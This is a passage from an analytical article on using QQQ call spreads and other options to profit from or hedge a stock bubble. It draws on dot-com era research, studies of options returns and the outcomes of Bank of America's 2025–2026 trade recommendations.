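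The managers had raised this proportion from 16% to 29% in the third quarter of 1999, just before the group's final rise of almost 100%. They also tended to cut their holdings of a company before its shares collapsed and to switch to technology shares that were still rising. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. The managers had no such advantage in other sectors, which suggests that they understood the bubble and were not just good at picking shares.

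The managers' filings left out short positions (bets on a fall) and options, so the funds could have used these to bet against technology. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns and found that such bets had not cancelled out the technology holdings. They were careful about how much the study could prove, as it covers one bubble and managers who owned only about 0.3% of all US shares.

Individual investors did much worse. According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), institutions sold heavily when technology shares began to fall in March 2000, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster. The evidence that riding a bubble can be profitable therefore comes from professionals, who were able to sell their shares to individuals.

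The hedge funds' success also supports the QQQ trade less than it seems to. The funds did well by moving from one company to another, whereas a QQQ call spread is a bet on the whole index that expires on a fixed date.

### Managers who have to keep up

Two famous fund managers made opposite choices during the dot-com boom, and both lost out. Julian Robertson of Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares. Tiger's returns couldn't keep up with those of funds that did, and Tiger closed before the bubble burst. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, thought the shares were overvalued but held them anyway. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

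Clients often withdraw money from a fund after a bad year, which can force the manager to sell before prices return to normal. A manager can therefore have good reason to stay in an overpriced market even if its expected return is poor. The October note was for investors who feared falling behind in this way.

A call spread only partly solves their problem, because it caps the gain. In the earlier example, the fund trades at $100 and a three-month $105/$115 call spread costs $2.50. If the fund rises 20%, a manager who holds one spread and keeps the remaining $97.50 in cash at 4% interest earns about $8.50, less than half of what rivals earn. Buying three spreads would close the gap, but they cost $7.50, and the manager loses all of that if the fund stays at $100.

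### Owning fewer shares instead

Owning less of the fund is a much simpler way to limit losses. The table compares the spread with a portfolio of $25 in the fund and $75 in cash. The two start with similar exposure, because the spread at first gains or loses about 22 cents for every dollar the fund moves.

| Fund after three months | $25 in the fund, $75 in cash | One call spread, $97.50 in cash |
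|---|---|---|
| +20% | +$5.75 | +$8.50 |
| +8% | +$2.75 | +$1.50 |
| 0% | +$0.75 | −$1.50 |
| −12% | −$2.25 | −$1.50 |
| −30% | −$6.75 | −$1.50 |

The spread does better than the plain mix of shares and cash only if the fund falls by more than about 9% or rises by between 10% and 31%. With volatility of 28%, the fund would end between −9% and +10% about half the time.

Compared with owning fewer shares, the spread is mainly a bet on a large move in either direction, which the team expects when its bubble indicator is high.

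The mix also has no expiry date, so its owner doesn't have to be right within three months. Cash paid a reasonable rate in autumn 2026, but much of the interest only made up for consumer price inflation, which was 3.4% over the year, according to Invesco.

### Do buyers of index options make money?

Large moves make options a good purchase only if they are larger than the options' price already implies, and for stock indexes they usually haven't been. The VIX has averaged a little under 20 since 1990, while the S&P 500's actual volatility over the following month has averaged roughly 16.

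Peter Carr and Liuren Wu measured this gap in *Variance Risk Premiums* (2009), using options on five stock indexes and 35 companies from 1996 to early 2003. Implied variance, the square of implied volatility, was well above realized variance for the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average. To measure the effect on buyers, Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway combined calls and puts in *Expected Option Returns* (2001) so that the market's direction had little effect on returns. Buyers of these combinations lost about 3% a week on average, based on S&P index options from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s.

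Calls alone are harder to judge, because they gain when the market rises, which it usually does. Coval and Shumway found that index calls earned more than shares on average, but too little for their risk. But in *Returns of Claims on the Upside* (2010), Gurdip Bakshi, Dilip Madan and George Panayotov found that calls with strikes far above the index lost money on average, both on the S&P 500 and on major foreign indexes, and that calls with higher strikes did worse.

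This is a reason to prefer spreads, because the investor sells one of those expensive high-strike calls. If implied volatility is 28% but the fund's true volatility turns out to be 24%, then under the standard formula a buyer of the $105 call pays $3.93 for something worth $3.16, or about 24% too much, while a buyer of the spread pays $2.50 for about $2.25 of value, or 11% too much.

Investors who sell puts to pay for the spread also collect the gap between implied and realized volatility, so the financed version should look cheaper on average. But they earn that income for bearing the risk of a crash, which a client worried about a bubble wanted to avoid.

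The averages might not hold in a bubble. For example, buying options on the technology giants just before their results in late July 2026 could have paid well, because the shares moved more than the options had implied. But in 2025 the index's implied volatility rose more than its realized volatility, according to a Bank of America note reported by Structured Retail Products. Correlation between shares was so low that their moves largely offset each other, so buyers of index options were paying for movement that mostly occurred in individual shares.

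### Paying the premium again and again

Bubbles can last for years, but options usually expire within months. An investor who wants to stay in has to keep buying new ones, and the result depends on when and how quickly prices rise.

Suppose an investor buys a new three-month spread every quarter. The strikes are always 5% and 15% above the fund's current price, and the spread always costs 2.5% of that price. The table leaves out interest:

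| Path of the fund | One share | A new spread every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Up 4% in each of eight quarters | +$37 | −$23 |
| Flat for six quarters, then up 17% in each of two | +$37 | +$1 |
| Up 4% in each of eight quarters, then down 50% in the ninth | −$32 | −$26 |

In the first row, the fund gains 37% in two years, and every spread expires worthless because the fund never gains 5% within a quarter. Even after the crash in the third row, the options buyer is only $6 better off than the shareholder. Interest on the unspent cash would add about $7 or $8 in each case.

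The example is a little harsh. Implied volatility would probably fall during such a steady climb, making the spreads cheaper, and an investor could choose lower strikes or longer expiry dates. Still, the spread does well in a fast rise, and a bubble that climbs slowly can cost an investor a lot in premiums before it bursts.

### The October 2025 trade

The team's earlier recommendations are a better test than invented examples, though only a few had public terms. The most complete terms are for the October 2025 call spread, which was said to return seven times its price. Both strikes were above QQQ's price at the time, according to Advisor Perspectives. The fund was trading at about $603, so it had to reach $660 by late March 2026 to make the required 9.4% rise.

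It never did. Macrotrends' *Invesco QQQ* (2026) lists QQQ's highest price up to April 10, 2026 as $637.01. Stock Unlock's *QQQ* (2026) lists a close of $562.58 on March 27, and StatMuse (2026) gives $577.18 for the end of the month, both below where the fund started. A client who held the spread to expiry in the last days of March therefore lost the entire premium, while someone who had bought the fund itself was down about 7% on March 27.

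The reported payoff also looks too high. If implied volatility was 18%, the standard formula gives about a 27% chance of a 9.4% rise in six months. A spread that reached its full value at that point should have returned less than three times its cost, not seven. More likely, $660 was the lower strike and the sevenfold profit needed a much bigger rise. Joe Mazzola of Schwab mentioned a $660 call when discussing the trade, which supports this reading, though the spread expired worthless in either case.

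Clients could have sold at a profit. QQQ closed at $634.15 on October 29, 2025, about 5% above its starting price. If the strikes were $660 and $720 and implied volatility was still 18%, the spread would have been worth about 55% more than it cost. Mazzola's suggestion to sell after a gain of 30% or 40% would have worked for anyone who acted on it in those weeks.

Goyal was right in October that the bubble had further room to inflate. QQQ closed April at $667.74, above the $660 level only a month after the options had expired, and ended May at $738.31, according to Convex Trade's *Nasdaq 100 ETF (QQQ) in 2026* (2026). A shareholder who held through the fall was up about 22% by the end of May. The options buyer had also been right that the bubble would keep inflating, but lost everything put into the trade because the options expired too early.

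One loss is still weak evidence of whether the trade was a good bet. A trade that pays seven times its cost needs to succeed only once in eight attempts to break even. At those odds, a client who made five such trades would lose all five about half the time. It would take dozens of similar trades to tell skill from luck.

### The trades of 2026

In spring 2026 Goyal's team called the rebound in US shares an "upside crash", a rise so fast that investors feel forced to chase it. The Nasdaq had just risen for 13 days in a row. AllMind's *Bank of America says stocks just went through an 'upside crash'* reports that the team recommended call spreads on QQQ and on the VIX, but it gives no strikes, so nobody can calculate a return from it. But QQQ gained more than 10% in May alone, so QQQ spreads with strikes not far above the market probably did very well.

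The timing of the June recommendation was worse. QQQ barely rose in the third quarter, so a three-month call spread bought at the end of June, with both strikes more than 1% above the market, would have expired worthless. But the strikes were not public, and a longer-dated spread could have been sold at a better price during the record highs of early October.

The hedge the team recommended in June had clearer terms. Clients would buy a December 2026 put on QQQ and sell one on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, both with a strike of $600. Økonomisk Ugebrev gave the options' deltas as 14 and 9. Traders often read deltas as rough probabilities. On that reading, option prices implied about a 14% chance that QQQ would end below $600 and a 9% chance that SPY would.

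The bank reported that a similar trade would have made money in both the dot-com crash and the 2022 decline, with a reward of about 4.3 times the risk. But the Nasdaq fell further than the S&P 500 in both periods, and the trade depends on that. The test doesn't show what the trade would have cost in the years between. The trade could also lose badly in a crash that hit the S&P 500 harder. If SPY fell to $560 while QQQ held above $600, the client would owe $40 a share and receive nothing.

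The bank had recommended protection against an AI-led fall. The fall came, but by early December neither put looked likely to pay. QQQ usually trades at about 1/41 of the Nasdaq 100's level, which puts it near $760 on October 6. If it then fell as much as the Nasdaq Composite, it was near $665 on December 4 and had to drop another 10% by the middle of the month for the $600 put to be worth exercising. The $600 strike was too low after the summer's gains. A client who sold the position during the panic of early November may have done better.

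The team's favourite trade in August, which Bao described as a December put spread on the S&P 500, was probably moving in the team's favour. By November 24 the index was about 5% below its end-of-May level, but the trade's result depends on strike prices that Bao did not give.

### What the bank earns

Bank of America makes money when clients trade options. A dealer quotes one price to buyers and a slightly lower one to sellers, and it keeps the difference, minus the cost of managing its own risk. This income doesn't depend on whether the client's bet succeeds.

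An investor who moves some money from shares to cash may trade once and then do nothing for years, while one who follows the options advice buys two options, perhaps adds a put, and repeats the trades when the options expire. A bank therefore has a commercial reason to favour the options advice, even if its strategists believe what they wrote. Large banks don't publish the income from individual recommendations, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

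The usual reply is that the clients are professionals who can judge the terms themselves. That is a good reply for QQQ options, which trade on exchanges in huge volumes. A client can see the premium, check it against the standard formula and trade through another firm if Bank of America's price is poor. The bank would also lose clients if its ideas kept costing them money.

The reply is much weaker for the hybrids, which have no public price. A client who hears that a hybrid costs 60% less than an ordinary call still needs to know whether it should cost 70% less. Someone who can't estimate how shares and interest rates will move together has to rely on the dealer or ask several dealers for quotes.

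Newspaper readers are in the worst position, because the press accounts leave out the strikes, expiry dates and premiums, which determine whether a call spread is a reasonable bet.

### Who could use this advice?

The call spread makes most sense for an investor who would otherwise own the whole fund, fears a large fall and cannot risk missing a quick rise. A professional manager under pressure from clients may be in that position. The manager would have to replace shares with spreads, keep most of the proceeds of the sale in cash, and accept losing several premiums in a row. Such a manager would have lost far less with spreads than with shares in the fall after October 6.

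It makes little sense as an addition to QQQ shares an investor already owns. It is also a poor match for people saving over decades, because they can wait for prices to recover, as QQQ's owners did in spring 2026, while an option holder can wait only until the option expires. Those who find the risk too high can reduce it by owning less.

Selling puts to pay for the spread suits even fewer investors. The seller needs enough cash to meet margin calls during a panic and should be willing to own the fund at the put's strike price. An investor who expects a bubble to burst is unlikely to want that obligation, even if the trade costs little at the start.
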